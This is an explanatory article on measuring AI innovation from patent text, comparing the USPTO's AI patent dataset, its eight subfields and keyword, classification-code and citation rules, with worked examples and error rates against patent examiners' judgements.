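# Measuring artificial intelligence innovation from patent text: classification methods and their reliability across technology subfields

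## What patents can show about AI, and the terms needed to judge a count

A patent is a legal right to stop others from using an invention. In the United States it lasts twenty years from the filing date. To get one, the inventor must describe the invention in enough detail that a skilled person could build it, and the patent office publishes the description. These descriptions form a dated, searchable record of several decades of invention, which economists often use. *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* (Lerner and Seru, 2017) lists almost 70 papers using patent data that appeared in the three leading finance journals between 2005 and 2017.

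Artificial intelligence (AI) patents are hard to look up because neither the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) nor its Chinese counterpart has an official classification for them (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Patents in the United States and China*). Anyone who counts AI patents must therefore first decide, usually with software, which documents qualify, and any error in that decision affects the count.

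### What a patent document contains

Suppose a company invents a machine that grades apples with a camera. Its patent application has a title, perhaps "Produce sorting apparatus", and an abstract, a one-paragraph summary. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the patent legally protects. The first might cover a conveyor, a camera and a processor that grades each apple with a trained neural network. The description, usually the longest part, explains how to build and run the machine, often with variants that the claims don't cover. This affects counts of AI patents, because an applicant can mention machine learning once in the description, as one possible way to tune the conveyor, and claim only the conveyor.

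The document also lists citations to earlier patents and papers that bear on the invention. Unlike references in a journal article, they serve a legal purpose, which is to separate the new claims from what already existed. Lerner and Seru report in an appendix that examiners, not applicants, add about 60% of them. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the inventor had read the cited work.

Patent offices also assign each document one or more technology codes under a classification scheme such as the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC) or the International Patent Classification (IPC). The apple grader would probably get one code for sorting articles and another for image recognition. Examiners use the codes to route applications to the right group and to search earlier patents, so the scheme may not suit statistical work. Offices also split, add and retire codes as technology changes.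 Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, could not rerun the searches behind the dataset's first release unchanged, because newer codes had replaced many of the old ones.

Finally, a patent record lists dates, the inventors' names and the owner's name, which let economists tie an invention to a firm and a place. Matching owners' names to firms takes work, since the US ownership data contain, for example, several hundred variants of "IBM".

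### Applications, grants and delay

An application is a request for a patent, and a grant is the patent right itself. Before a patent is granted, an examiner searches earlier patents and other sources to judge whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Applicants often narrow their claims during this process, and some abandon their applications. In *The Real-Time View*, Crouch (2026) put the success rate at about 75% of applications.

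The USPTO publishes most applications 18 months after filing, whether or not an examiner has looked at them, and publishes the patent separately if it grants one, so a single invention can produce two documents. Counting documents overstates the number of inventions, while counting only grants leaves out pending and refused applications. Economists have mostly preferred grants, partly because the economic value lies in them and partly because the US office kept applications confidential until 2000. A yearly count that mixes both kinds of document rises once the published applications begin, even if the number of inventions does not.

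The USPTO grants patents slowly. Its director, Squires (2026), told Congress in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that, as of February 2026, applicants waited an average of 22.2 months from filing for the examiner's first response and 27.9 months for a final decision. Both averages had risen over the previous year because the office was working through its oldest cases first. In April 2026, about 777,000 applications were still waiting for a first review (USPTO, 2026). Some applications take much longer than average, and Lerner and Seru describe software applications that took ten years or more. They warn that many databases understate the wait, because an applicant who divides or refines a filing gets a new application date.

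The delay distorts the most recent years of a series most. Researchers prefer to date inventions by filing year because it is closer to the time of discovery, but a database of grants contains only the applications that the patent office has already approved. Lerner and Seru show that in one standard database ending in 2006, the number of patents by filing year peaked in 2001 and then dropped steeply, although companies were filing more applications every year. Computer patents had the longest lag of the broad fields they compared, so the problem is likely to be especially serious for AI counts.

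A patent application filed in January 2022 and granted after the average 28 months would become a patent in May 2024, too late for a dataset that ends in 2023. Even the published applications in such a dataset include few first filed after mid-2022, so it includes little of the surge in work on large language models that followed ChatGPT's release that November.

### What a count leaves out

Research and development (R&D) spending, the obvious alternative to patents, is a poor measure of AI innovation. Firms need to report R&D only when it is material to their accounts, and they typically give a single figure for the whole company, so outsiders cannot separate out the AI portion. Spending is also an input, so it doesn't show what a firm produced. Lerner and Seru note that Nokia spent more than three times as much on R&D as Apple between the 2001 and 2011 fiscal years. A patent at least records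 a particular result, with a date and an owner.

The economist Matt Clancy reviews the evidence in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* and concludes that firms patent fewer than half of their inventions. In one survey of manufacturers that he cites, companies said they patented 49% of their new products and less than a third of their new processes. The product figure was below a third in 8 of the 34 industries and around two thirds in 4 others.

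Secrecy accounts for part of the gap. Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) note in *Drivers of employment dynamics of AI innovators*, their study of companies that patent AI, that a process is easier to hide than a product that a rival can buy and take apart. Much of AI is probably easy to hide. A company that trains a model on its own data and runs it on its own servers shows customers only the output, and it may see little reason to publish the method. Open publication also adds to the gap. Researchers release many AI methods as papers or free code without filing for a patent, and once a method is public, nobody else can validly patent it.

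Patent law also treats technologies unevenly, and software is close to the limit of what can be patented. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. European law excludes computer programs "as such". A court ruling can therefore change the number of AI patents even when inventors' work stays the same. Such rulings also give patent lawyers a reason to present an algorithm as part of a machine, which makes it harder for readers to tell AI software from AI hardware.

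The importance firms place on patents also varies with their size. In survey data that Clancy reports, 69% of firms with over $1 billion in annual sales rated patents as somewhat or very important, against 24% of firms with sales below $10 million. A small AI company and a large one might therefore invent equally often but file very different numbers of patents.

Patents differ enormously in value, but a raw count gives them all the same weight. Owners must pay fees to keep a US patent in force, and many decide it is not worth the money. Of the patents granted in 1994, owners had abandoned 20% after four years and almost 60% before the end of the term. Citations from later patents also vary widely. Patents of listed US firms between 1926 and 2010 received about ten on average, but 16% received none and the top 5% received more than 38.

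Patents are still useful despite these problems. Clancy calls them a biased sample of invention, but thinks researchers can handle the bias by comparing like with like, such as the same firm in different years or firms of similar size within one industry. Simply comparing two countries' AI patent totals does not control for this bias. Clancy also re-examined 37 of his own reviews that drew on both patent and non-patent evidence, and judged that the two basically agreed about 85% of the time. This is encouraging, although he was assessing his own work.

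### Why AI is hard to pick out

The problems so far affect every technology. AI has an extra one because it is largely a method, and people put methods inside other things. The apple grader is both an AI invention and a piece of farm machinery. Someone could use much the same neural network to inspect welds or read X-rays, and the patent documents would fall under different parts of the classification. If the examiner gave the apple grader only its sorting code, a search by AI-related codes would miss it.

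Damioli and colleagues state that AI has no established boundary and that there is no agreed method for finding it in patents. They searched titles and abstracts in every field of technology for AI keywords, because restricting the search to chosen classification codes would have assumed in advance where AI appears. Pairolero and colleagues also aimed to find AI "wherever it exists across technologies", but used a trained classifier instead of a keyword list.

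A broader search brings in more doubtful cases. If the apple grader used a fixed rule instead of a neural network, rejecting any apple more than a tenth brown, it would still take a picture and act on what is in it, but sensible people could disagree about whether that counts as computer vision. Pairolero and colleagues found that many real US applications describe the movement and manipulation of data through programmable logic, and their reviewers had difficulty deciding when this amounted to AI. The "true" label that researchers use to measure a classifier's errors is therefore a human judgement, and not a very stable one near the boundary.

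### Measuring the errors

A classifier here means any procedure that sorts documents into AI and not AI. Suppose experts have read all 1,000 patents in a set and agree that 50 contain AI. The prevalence, meaning the share of true AI documents in the set, is 5%. A classifier labels 60 of the patents as AI.

| | Labelled AI | Labelled not AI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly AI | 40 | 10 | 50 |
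| Truly not AI | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of documents labelled AI that are AI, and recall is the share of true AI documents that the classifier labels AI. If a classifier labels 60 documents AI, and 40 of them are among the 50 true AI documents, its precision is 40 / 60, or 67%, because 20 of the documents it labelled are not AI. Its recall is 40 / 50, or 80%, because it missed 10 AI documents.

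The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier needs both to be high to score well. Labelling all 1,000 patents as AI would give 100% recall but only 5% precision. The ordinary average of those is 52.5%, while the F1 score is below 0.10.

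Accuracy is the share of all documents that get the correct label, AI or not. In the table it is (40 + 930) / 1,000, or 97%. A classifier that labels every document "not AI" gets 950 of the 1,000 right, so it is 95% accurate but finds no AI patents. Its accuracy is only two percentage points below that of the classifier in the table, which finds four fifths of them. Fang and colleagues raise this objection to the accuracy reported for the first US dataset, and it holds wherever AI is a small minority of the documents.

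Precision has a subtler weakness, since it depends on prevalence, the share of patents in the test set that are AI. Suppose the same classifier is applied to a different set of 1,000 patents, of which 500 are AI. It still finds 80% of the AI patents, now 400, and still wrongly flags about 2% of the others, now about 11. Its precision rises from 67% to about 97%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence of AI in the test set.

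A classifier can also produce a correct total from a bad list. The classifier in the table labels 60 patents as AI when there are 50, so its count is 20% too high. Another might label exactly 50 patents, of which only 30 are AI. Its total would be correct even though 20 of the patents on its list were wrong, and an economist who used that list to identify the firms that invent AI would be misled without seeing any error in the total.

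Most modern classifiers first give a document a predicted score between 0 and 1, which people often read as the classifier's confidence that the document is AI. The classifier then labels the document "AI" if its score is at or above a threshold.

The main public source of such scores for US patents is the USPTO's Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD), which scores each document separately for eight subfields of AI, from speech to AI hardware. PatentsView's *Innovation through Artificial Intelligence Patents* reports that the original AIPD, released in 2021, covers 13.2 million patent documents published through 2020. Pairolero and colleagues describe the AIPD 2023, which covers 15.4 million documents published from 1976 through 2023.

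The FGYZ classifier, named after the initials of Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu, is a newer attempt at the same task. Fang and colleagues took PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent text, and trained it further on labelled examples from the AIPD. They then applied it to granted patents only, from the United States and China.

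## Defining AI and dividing it into subfields

The AIPD and the FGYZ classifier both use the definition of AI that USPTO economists developed for *Inventing AI* (Toole, Pairolero et al., 2020). They divided AI into eight parts after reviewing the literature and consulting examiners who handle AI applications. The definition is deliberately broad and doesn't depend on neural networks or any other particular method, so both a rule-based expert system from 1985 and a large language model can count as AI.

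Toole and colleagues compared the USPTO classifier with two earlier searches, which they reran on US patent documents. A search by the economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern returned 52,442 documents, and one by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, returned 294,470. The USPTO classifier labelled 1,262,041 documents as AI, 24 times as many as the smaller search returned. The gap arises partly because a trained classifier can find patents that no keyword matches, and partly because the definitions of AI differ. The classifier put 769,171 documents under planning and control and 149,278 under machine learning, which is what most people now mean by AI. Pairolero and colleagues suggest that researchers who want a narrower definition keep only some subfields. Keeping only machine learning would remove almost nine tenths of the AI documents.

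### The eight subfields

The table combines the short definitions in Pairolero and colleagues with example patents from an appendix by Fang and colleagues.

| Subfield | What it covers | Example invention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Methods that learn from data | A neural network that trains without repeated passes |
| Computer vision | Methods that extract information from images and video | Software that finds biological structures in medical images |
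| Speech | Methods that work out a sequence of words from sound | A neural network that identifies a sound from its frequencies |
| Natural language processing | Methods for understanding and using human language | A system that splits web pages into parts for translation |
| Knowledge processing | Methods that represent facts and derive new ones | A system that picks the best software agent for a task |
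| Planning and control | Methods that find and carry out plans to reach a goal | A controller that cools a computer processor |
| AI hardware | Physical hardware designed to run AI software | A digital filter that cleans noisy data |
| Evolutionary computation | Methods that imitate evolution, such as mutating candidate solutions and keeping the best | An optimiser that crossbreeds solutions from several populations |

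Fang and colleagues also give longer definitions, which widen some subfields considerably. Their machine learning entry lists fuzzy logic, regression and "intelligent searching" along with neural networks. Regression, which fits a line or curve to data, is an ordinary statistical method that engineers used long before anyone called it AI. The computer vision entry includes enhancing and restoring images, so a program that sharpens a photograph could count as computer vision without recognising anything in it.

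Speech has the opposite problem, because its definition covers only recognizing words, while the classification codes that Toole and colleagues used to find examples also cover speech synthesis and speaker identification. The example patent in the table is for identifying sounds, and its abstract doesn't mention words. A classifier learns only from the examples, so its labels follow them where they differ from the written definition.

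The subfields overlap by design. A voice assistant, for example, belongs in speech, natural language processing and probably machine learning. Fang and colleagues found that 46% of US AI patents fall into at least two subfields, even after they dropped evolutionary computation for lack of examples. Under the search codes that Toole and colleagues list, any patent that qualifies as an example of evolutionary computation also qualifies as one of machine learning. Their eight subfield counts add up to about 2.6 million documents, twice the number that the classifier labelled as AI. The overlap may also be growing. The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* reports that the average AI patent named about 2 technologies in 2014 and more than 3.5 by 2023.

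### Other ways to divide AI

The AIPD's list mixes different kinds of category. Machine learning and evolutionary computation are techniques, vision and speech are tasks, and AI hardware is a physical product. WIPO's scheme separates techniques from tasks. It sorts AI patents by technique (such as machine learning or fuzzy logic), functional application (such as computer vision), and application field (such as transport or agriculture). The apple grader from the previous section would get an entry under each, so an economist can see where people use AI as well as how it works. The AIPD has no application fields, although researchers can partly make up for this by using each patent's classification codes. WIPO's scheme has no separate category for AI chips.

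Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, starts from the subject classification of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. That classification follows research topics, so unlike the AIPD, it has a heading for distributed AI, in which several programs work together. It also lists machine learning beside artificial intelligence instead of under it, so counting only the "artificial intelligence" heading would miss most of the current field.

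The AIPD has no subfield for robots, so a robot patent counts only if it fits another subfield, such as vision or planning. Cockburn and colleagues gave robotics its own field, alongside learning systems and symbolic systems (programs that reason with explicit rules). *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies* (D'Alessandro, 2025) reduces these three fields to two. One combines learning and symbolic systems, and the other, "Robotics and Autonomous Systems", covers machines that act in the physical world, including robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

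Dividing AI into domains such as software and robotics has drawbacks. A neural network and a hand-written expert system fall in the same domain, so the division can't show one replacing the other. It also separates near-synonyms, with "computer vision" as a keyword for the software domain and "machine vision" for the robotics domain. Some of the robotics terms that D'Alessandro weights most heavily, such as "quadcopter" and "inverse kinematic" (calculating the joint angles that put a robot's hand in a given place), describe machines that may contain no AI. Neither keyword list has a term for AI chips.

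*The “Gold Rush” in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) instead separates traditional robotics from robotics with AI functions. This seems better suited to counting AI, because few people would call a welding robot that repeats a fixed path intelligent. Researchers still have to decide which functions are AI.

The AIPD has no separate category for generative AI. Generative AI patents would mostly fall under machine learning, language or vision, where users of the dataset can't tell them from older work. WIPO tracks generative AI separately and reports tens of thousands of new patent families (groups of related filings for one invention) in 2024 and 2025. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) also covers generative AI, using a search designed to be easy to update. An earlier OECD study instead narrowed its scope by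 picking out a "core" of AI patents from a wider group of AI-related ones.

### What makes a subfield well defined

Some of the eight subfields are much easier to apply than others. Four properties seem to matter, and a researcher could test each on a sample of patents.

A distinctive input or output is probably the most useful feature for assigning a patent to an AI subfield. Speech patents involve sound and vision patents involve images, and a reader can look for either in the claims. Machine learning can work on any kind of data, so the input is little help in deciding whether a patent belongs to that subfield.

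Keyword searches and text classifiers both depend on vocabulary, which changes over time. "Genetic algorithm", a term already in use in the 1990s, would probably still work well for searching recent patents, but much of the language of machine learning is newer. When D'Alessandro compiled his keywords, he split the scientific literature into four periods, partly so that the many recent papers wouldn't crowd out older terms.

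A dedicated classification code helps identify a subfield if most patents that carry it belong to that subfield. The CPC has a group for speech recognition, whose title makes its contents fairly clear. For planning and control, Toole and colleagues searched codes for adaptive control systems and for administration and management, the latter of which include much ordinary business software. They used a commercial database's AI label to pick out the relevant patents.

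The hardest thing to establish about a definition of AI is that it clearly separates AI from ordinary computing. The test is whether informed people who read the same patents separately agree on which ones are AI.

The ratings below are the author's own judgement, based on the definitions and search codes, and not a published result.

| Subfield | Distinctive input or output | Stable vocabulary | Dedicated codes | Clear line from ordinary computing |
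|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Strong | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| Computer vision | Strong | Medium | Strong | Medium |
| Evolutionary computation | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Natural language processing | Medium | Medium | Strong | Medium |
| Machine learning | Weak | Medium | Strong | Medium |
| AI hardware | Medium | Weak | Medium | Weak |
| Knowledge processing | Weak | Weak | Medium | Weak |
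| Planning and control | Weak | Weak | Medium | Weak |

Natural language processing gets only a medium rating for its input because word processors and search engines also handle text. For example, the abstract of the translation patent in the first table describes splitting, numbering and queuing pieces of a web page, but no method of translating them. Knowledge processing is similarly hard to distinguish from databases, which also store facts and return them on request. Evolutionary computation does well on three of the four properties, but the USPTO's original search found only 82 examples of it, which may be too few for a classifier to learn from.

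Disagreements between patent examiners offer a partial check on these ratings. Pairs of examiners compared 800 documents with all eight definitions. The counts in Pairolero and colleagues imply that both examiners found speech in 24 documents and disagreed on about 14. For planning and control, both found it in 50 and disagreed on about 200. AI hardware fits the ratings less well. Both examiners found it in 21 documents and disagreed on about 23, almost the same as for computer vision, though these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

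Other readers have agreed far more often. Erana and Finlayson (2024), in *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime*, asked students with at least two years of AI research experience to label patents that were hard for a preliminary classifier to place. The students' agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The counts in Toole and colleagues give a kappa of about 0.28 for the 368 documents that the examiners read from outside the training examples. The two groups read different documents, and the students, who came from one laboratory, only had to decide whether each patent was AI, while the examiners worked through eight definitions. People with the same training may agree about what AI is without having a definition that outsiders could apply.

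### Cases at the boundary

Two of the examples that Fang and colleagues chose are hard to place. The one for planning and control is a fuzzy-logic controller for cooling a processor (US9857809B2). It reads the current power levels of a fan and an electric cooler, applies a set of rules and sets a new level for the cooler. Fuzzy logic replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees, so such a controller might treat the fan as 70% "fast" and 30% "medium", apply the rules for both and blend the results.

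The controller can reasonably be called AI, since researchers have long treated fuzzy logic as part of the field and the controller serves a goal, though a household thermostat does much the same job with a simpler rule. But the longer definition of planning mentions reasoning about the effects of actions and searching over possible plans, and the abstract describes neither. The controller might fit machine learning instead, because the longer definition of that subfield names fuzzy logic. It would not fit the short definition, methods that learn from data, because the abstract describes no learning.

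The example for AI hardware is a digital filter (US6519577B1) that uses Gray code, a way of writing numbers in binary so that neighbouring numbers differ in only one digit. Going from 3 to 4 changes three digits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in Gray code (010 to 110). The filter lines up several consecutive readings, adds up the ones in each digit position and compares each sum with a threshold. If the threshold is a simple majority, readings of 3, 3 and 7 (010, 010 and 100) produce 3 (010), which removes the stray 7.

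The abstract doesn't mention AI, learning or neural networks. An artificial neuron also adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so the full patent may well connect the invention to neural networks. Someone who read only the abstract would have little reason to think the patent covers anything but signal processing.

Pairolero and colleagues raise a different difficulty with quantum computers, which might speed up the training of AI but might also speed up cryptography, a use outside their definition of AI hardware. The definition depends on what the hardware is for, and general-purpose hardware has many uses. If an applicant describes a chip as a neural network accelerator, it easily meets the definition, but much the same chip described as a graphics processor may not. Patents that present AI software as part of a machine are also hard to classify, because a reader has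 to decide whether the hardware is part of the invention or only runs the software.

### Improving, using and mentioning AI

Even a perfect list of AI techniques would not settle how much AI an invention needs to count as an AI invention. Three versions of the apple grader illustrate the problem. In the first, the inventor improves AI itself by finding a way to train image-recognition networks with far fewer labelled photographs. In the second, the inventor uses AI without advancing it, by connecting a standard network to a camera and a conveyor. In the third, which appeared in the previous section, the inventor claims only the conveyor and mentions machine learning only in the description.

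The AIPD counts both new methods for training neural networks and machines that use a standard network. This broad scope suits a study of how AI changes farming, but in a study of which firms advance AI, it would mix firms that develop neural networks with firms that use them. A narrower set, such as the OECD's core patents, might work better there.

The AIPD would probably exclude the conveyor, because its classifiers use the abstract and claims but not the description. But applicants often add narrower claims after the main one, and one of these might cover "the conveyor of claim 1, wherein a trained model sets the speed". The text given to the classifiers would then include this phrase, so they might count the patent as AI even though the main claim covers a conveyor with no AI.

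## Finding AI patents with keywords, classification codes and citations

The simplest way to find AI patents is to write a rule, such as "count every patent with 'neural network' in its title", and have a computer apply it to millions of documents. Nobody has to label training examples, and anyone can see why a patent matched. Researchers have based these rules on the words in a patent, the codes that examiners assign to it and the research papers it cites.

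The rules often disagree about the same document. This invented patent, another version of the apple grader, shows how:

> *Produce sorting apparatus.* A camera photographs apples on a conveyor. A processor grades each apple using weights fitted to a training data set of photographs that inspectors have graded by hand. A gate diverts apples below a chosen grade.

The claims use the same wording as the abstract. Near the end of the description, the applicant adds that the processor "may use a neural network, a support vector machine, a decision tree or any other machine learning technique". The examiner assigns two CPC codes: B07C 5/342, for sorting objects by their optical properties, and G06T 7/0004, for inspecting products with image analysis. The patent cites one research paper, a food science article on how bruises discolour apple skin. The invention meets the USPTO's short definition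 of machine learning because the processor learns from data, so a good rule should find the patent.

### Keywords

A keyword search starts with a list of terms. Cockburn and colleagues compiled a few dozen, ranging from "machine learning" and "computer vision" to "robot", "sensor network" and "decision making". Other researchers take their terms from scientific papers. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* describes a team that found 374 publications with AI in the title, picked out 23 core papers, collected their keywords and extended the list with help from experts. Liu, Shapira and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping technological innovation dynamics in artificial intelligence domains*, used more than 100 terms from a search they had built earlier for research papers.

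However, patent applicants don't always use the same terms as researchers. For example, no keyword on Liu and colleagues' list matches "weights fitted to a training data set", although that phrase describes machine learning quite precisely.

The parts of a patent that are searched matter as much as the search terms. Cockburn and colleagues searched only titles, so their search would miss the apple grader, which is titled "Produce sorting apparatus". Liu and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and claims. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, used Cockburn and colleagues' terms and searched the description as well. Their search would find the apple grader, but only because of the list of techniques near the end of the description.

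Lists of possible techniques in patent descriptions are a common source of error in full-text searches. Applicants have good reason to name every technique that might work, since this shows that the invention isn't tied to one of them. A patent that claims only a conveyor would therefore count as AI if its description included AI techniques in such a list. Excluding descriptions from the search avoids this mistake but misses patents that name their AI technique only there.

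Many AI terms have other meanings. A transformer is a type of neural network but also a device that changes voltage. Search designers mostly deal with this by searching for phrases, such as "neural network" instead of "network". They can also require two words to appear close together, as WIPO does when it accepts "learning" up to three words before "algorithm". Or they can exclude a known false match, as Liu and colleagues do when they accept "PCNN", short for pulse-coupled neural network, but not "PCNNT".

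An unambiguous search term can still be too broad. Hötte and colleagues searched for patents using Cockburn and colleagues' terms, and 31% of the patents they found had a code in the CPC's "performing operations" section, which includes industrial robots. The share was 4% among the patents that the USPTO classifier labelled AI. The words "robot" and "robotic" probably explain much of the difference, since not every robot uses AI.

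### Classification codes

Examiners assign classification codes based on what an invention is, regardless of what the applicant calls it, so codes can identify AI patents that use unusual wording. They also work the same way in any language.

Cockburn and colleagues counted all 8,640 patents granted between 1990 and 2014 in two classes of the old US classification, 706 for artificial intelligence and 901 for robots. Adding the patents found by the title search raised the total to 13,615. Neither class would include the apple grader, which would belong with sorting machines or image analysis.

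A short list of classification codes can miss most AI patents. Liu and colleagues describe two earlier studies of patents worldwide between 2000 and 2016. Fujii and Managi used a single group of codes for computing models and found about 13,500 granted AI patents. Van Roy and colleagues used 49 keywords and found about 155,000 patent families, of which about 56,000 had led to a grant. That is roughly four times as many granted inventions, although some of the extra ones may be false matches.

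Longer code lists help because the CPC has AI codes inside other fields. For example, F02D 41/1405 covers engine control with neural networks, and a similar code covers injection moulding. WIPO and Liu and colleagues include these codes, so their searches can find AI in patents about engines or plastics. Neither list has a code for sorting machines. Whether a code search finds AI in an industry therefore depends partly on whether the CPC's maintainers saw a need for a separate code there.

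Even a good list goes out of date, because new codes usually lag behind the technology.

### WIPO's combined query

WIPO's 2019 query combines codes and keywords. The original has separate parts for Japanese patents, which Toole and colleagues left out when they adapted it for the United States. In their version, a document counts as AI if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. It has a code that WIPO accepts as AI without further evidence. Examples are G06N 3 (computing modelled on biology, including neural networks), G10L 15 (speech recognition) and G06K 9 (recognising characters or patterns).
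2. Its title, abstract or claims contain a phrase that WIPO accepts without further evidence, such as "machine learning", "expert system", "fuzzy logic", "random forest" or "chatbot".
3. It has both a code from a second list and a phrase from a second list. The codes include G06T 7 (image analysis), A61B 5 (medical measurement) and G06F 21 (computer security). The phrases include "clustering", "regression model", "objective function", "embedding" and "training data set".

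The third condition combines evidence that is too weak to use alone. A patent that mentions "clustering" might be describing particles in paint, and one with an image analysis code might only cover a way to measure the width of a crack. A patent with both is more likely to involve AI.

The apple grader patent meets only the third condition, because it has an image analysis code and contains the phrase "training data set". Toole and colleagues' version of the query searches for "data" and "set" as separate words, so it would have missed the patent if the applicant had written "training dataset".

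The examiner's choice of code matters just as much. If the examiner assigned the apple grader G06K 9 instead of G06T 7, it would count as AI, because the first condition ignores the text. The simpler machine from an earlier section, which rejects any apple more than a tenth brown, would also count as AI under G06K 9.

Some codes in the first list are very broad. G05D 1, for example, covers steering and automatic pilots for land, water, air and space vehicles, so a conventional ship's autopilot counts as AI. The third condition can also mislabel patents when a phrase has a second meaning within the same field. In computer security, "embedding" a watermark means hiding it in software to trace copies. A patent on such a method could have a G06F 21 code and the word "embedding", and the query would label it AI although the method involves no learning or reasoning.

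Other combined queries leave out the paired condition. Liu and colleagues count a patent if it matches any listed keyword or code. CSET, a research group at Georgetown, also combines codes with keywords.

Researchers who say they use WIPO's method do not all run the same search. Toole and colleagues looked for its phrases in titles, abstracts and claims. Lee, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge flows from science to AI technology*, used titles and abstracts, and *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) used only titles. The 2023 paper found about 132,000 US patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Hötte and colleagues, who included abstracts and claims, found 158,652 even though they started in 1990. To reproduce a count, a researcher needs the exact query and the text fields searched, as well as the method's name.

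### Citations to AI research

A third approach uses only citations. Hötte and colleagues label a patent as AI if it cites at least one scientific paper in the field "Computer Science; Artificial Intelligence".

Hötte and colleagues began with a public database that links US patents to the papers they cite. Its makers had used software to find references on the front page and in the body of each patent, and had given each link a confidence score. Hötte and colleagues kept the links that scored above three, of which 99.5% are correct and which include 93% of the real citations. They then checked the field of each cited paper and kept every patent with at least one link to an AI paper, which left 178,004 patents granted between 1990 and 2019.

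The 99.5% figure measures only how well the software matched references to papers, not how often a patent that cites an AI paper is itself an AI patent.

The method relies on the assumption that an invention that builds on AI research is likely to involve AI. Some evidence supports treating citations to papers as a sign of what the applicant knew. Examiners add many of the citations to earlier patents, but Lee and colleagues found only 182 examiner-added citations to papers in their dataset of AI patents.

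The method can't find a patent that cites no research, and in 2019 only about a third of new US patents cited any. An engineer who buys a standard neural network and connects it to a conveyor may have no reason to cite the paper that introduced the network. The apple grader patent cites a paper, but the paper is about bruises, so the method misses this patent too.

False matches are also likely. Companies in pharmaceutical manufacturing owned 17% of the patents found through citations, against about 1% of those found by each of the three other methods that Hötte and colleagues compared. Some of these patents may cover real uses of AI in drug discovery, but others might cite a paper on pattern recognition only because the inventors used it to analyse their laboratory data. Citing one AI paper is enough for a match, so a patent with a long list of scientific references is more likely to match.

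### One patent, five answers

The table shows what each rule makes of the apple grader.

| Rule | Matching evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cockburn and colleagues: terms in the title, or US classes 706 and 901 | None | Not AI |
| The same terms anywhere in the text, as in Hötte and colleagues | "Neural network" and "machine learning" in the description | AI |
| Liu and colleagues: terms in the title, abstract or claims, or a listed code | None | Not AI |
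| WIPO's combined query | "Training data set" together with an image analysis code | AI |
| At least one citation to an AI paper | None | Not AI |

Small changes to the document would reverse some of these labels without changing the machine it describes. Liu and colleagues' search would have found the patent if the abstract had included "neural network", and the full-text search would have missed it if the list of techniques had been deleted.

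### How the rules compare with examiners

Toole and colleagues tested their own classifier and two of these rules, Cockburn and colleagues' query and WIPO's query, against the judgement of patent examiners. They took 368 US documents that they had not used to train the original AIPD classifier. Two examiners read each one, and a third settled any disagreement about whether it contained AI. The examiners found AI in 40 documents.

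| Method | Labelled AI | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cockburn and colleagues' query | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 0 |
| WIPO's query | 6 | 4 | 67% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Original AIPD classifier | 37 | 15 | 41% | 38% | 0.39 |

WIPO's query missed 36 of the 40 AI documents. Cockburn and colleagues' query labelled nothing as AI, so the test can't measure its precision, although Toole and colleagues enter it as zero. Pairolero and colleagues describe the classifier as superior to the alternatives on this test. That is true for recall and the F1 score, but WIPO's query had higher precision. That precision is based on only six documents, so by a standard calculation the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 30% and 90%.

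The classifier's total of 37 is close to the examiners' 40 only because its errors almost cancelled out. It wrongly included 22 patents and missed 25 of the examiners' 40.

The test is also somewhat unfair to the rules, because its 368 documents exclude the AI examples that Toole and colleagues had picked to train the classifier. They had found those examples mainly through classification codes, several of which WIPO also uses. Examiners read 216 of these examples and judged 199 to be AI. WIPO's query returned 136 of the 216, so it must have found at least 119 of the 199, or about 60%. The query apparently does fairly well on patents that examiners file under AI codes and badly on other AI patents.

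The result also depends on the definition of AI, because the examiners applied the USPTO's broad definitions, which WIPO did not design its query to match. Some of the 36 missed documents may be planning or business software that WIPO never meant to count. The examiners also disagreed on some documents, and the third examiner decided 9 of the 40 AI labels. Even so, a recall of 10% is so low that differences over borderline cases seem unlikely to fully explain it.

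### Why researchers still use rules

Despite these results, rules remain popular. The OECD's 2025 method combines CPC groups with a list of AI keywords. In February 2026, Lee and colleagues chose WIPO's query over newer techniques because other researchers know and trust it. After replacing codes that patent offices had deleted or revised, they found 321,683 AI patents among US applications filed between 2002 and 2021. In March 2026, Guidetti and colleagues drew on the keyword lists of WIPO and the UK Intellectual Property Office.

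Transparency is one reason to search for AI patents by keyword or classification code. If a reader doubts that a patent is about AI, the researcher can point to the code or phrase that matched, and can remove it from the query if it causes too many errors. A neural network's score depends on millions of parameters, none of which explains the score on its own.

Applying several sets of rules also takes far less time than training and checking several classifiers, which makes it easy to test whether a result depends on the method. *AI technology specialization and national competitiveness* used key phrases for its main analysis, then repeated it with codes alone, with codes and keywords together, and with keywords in titles only.

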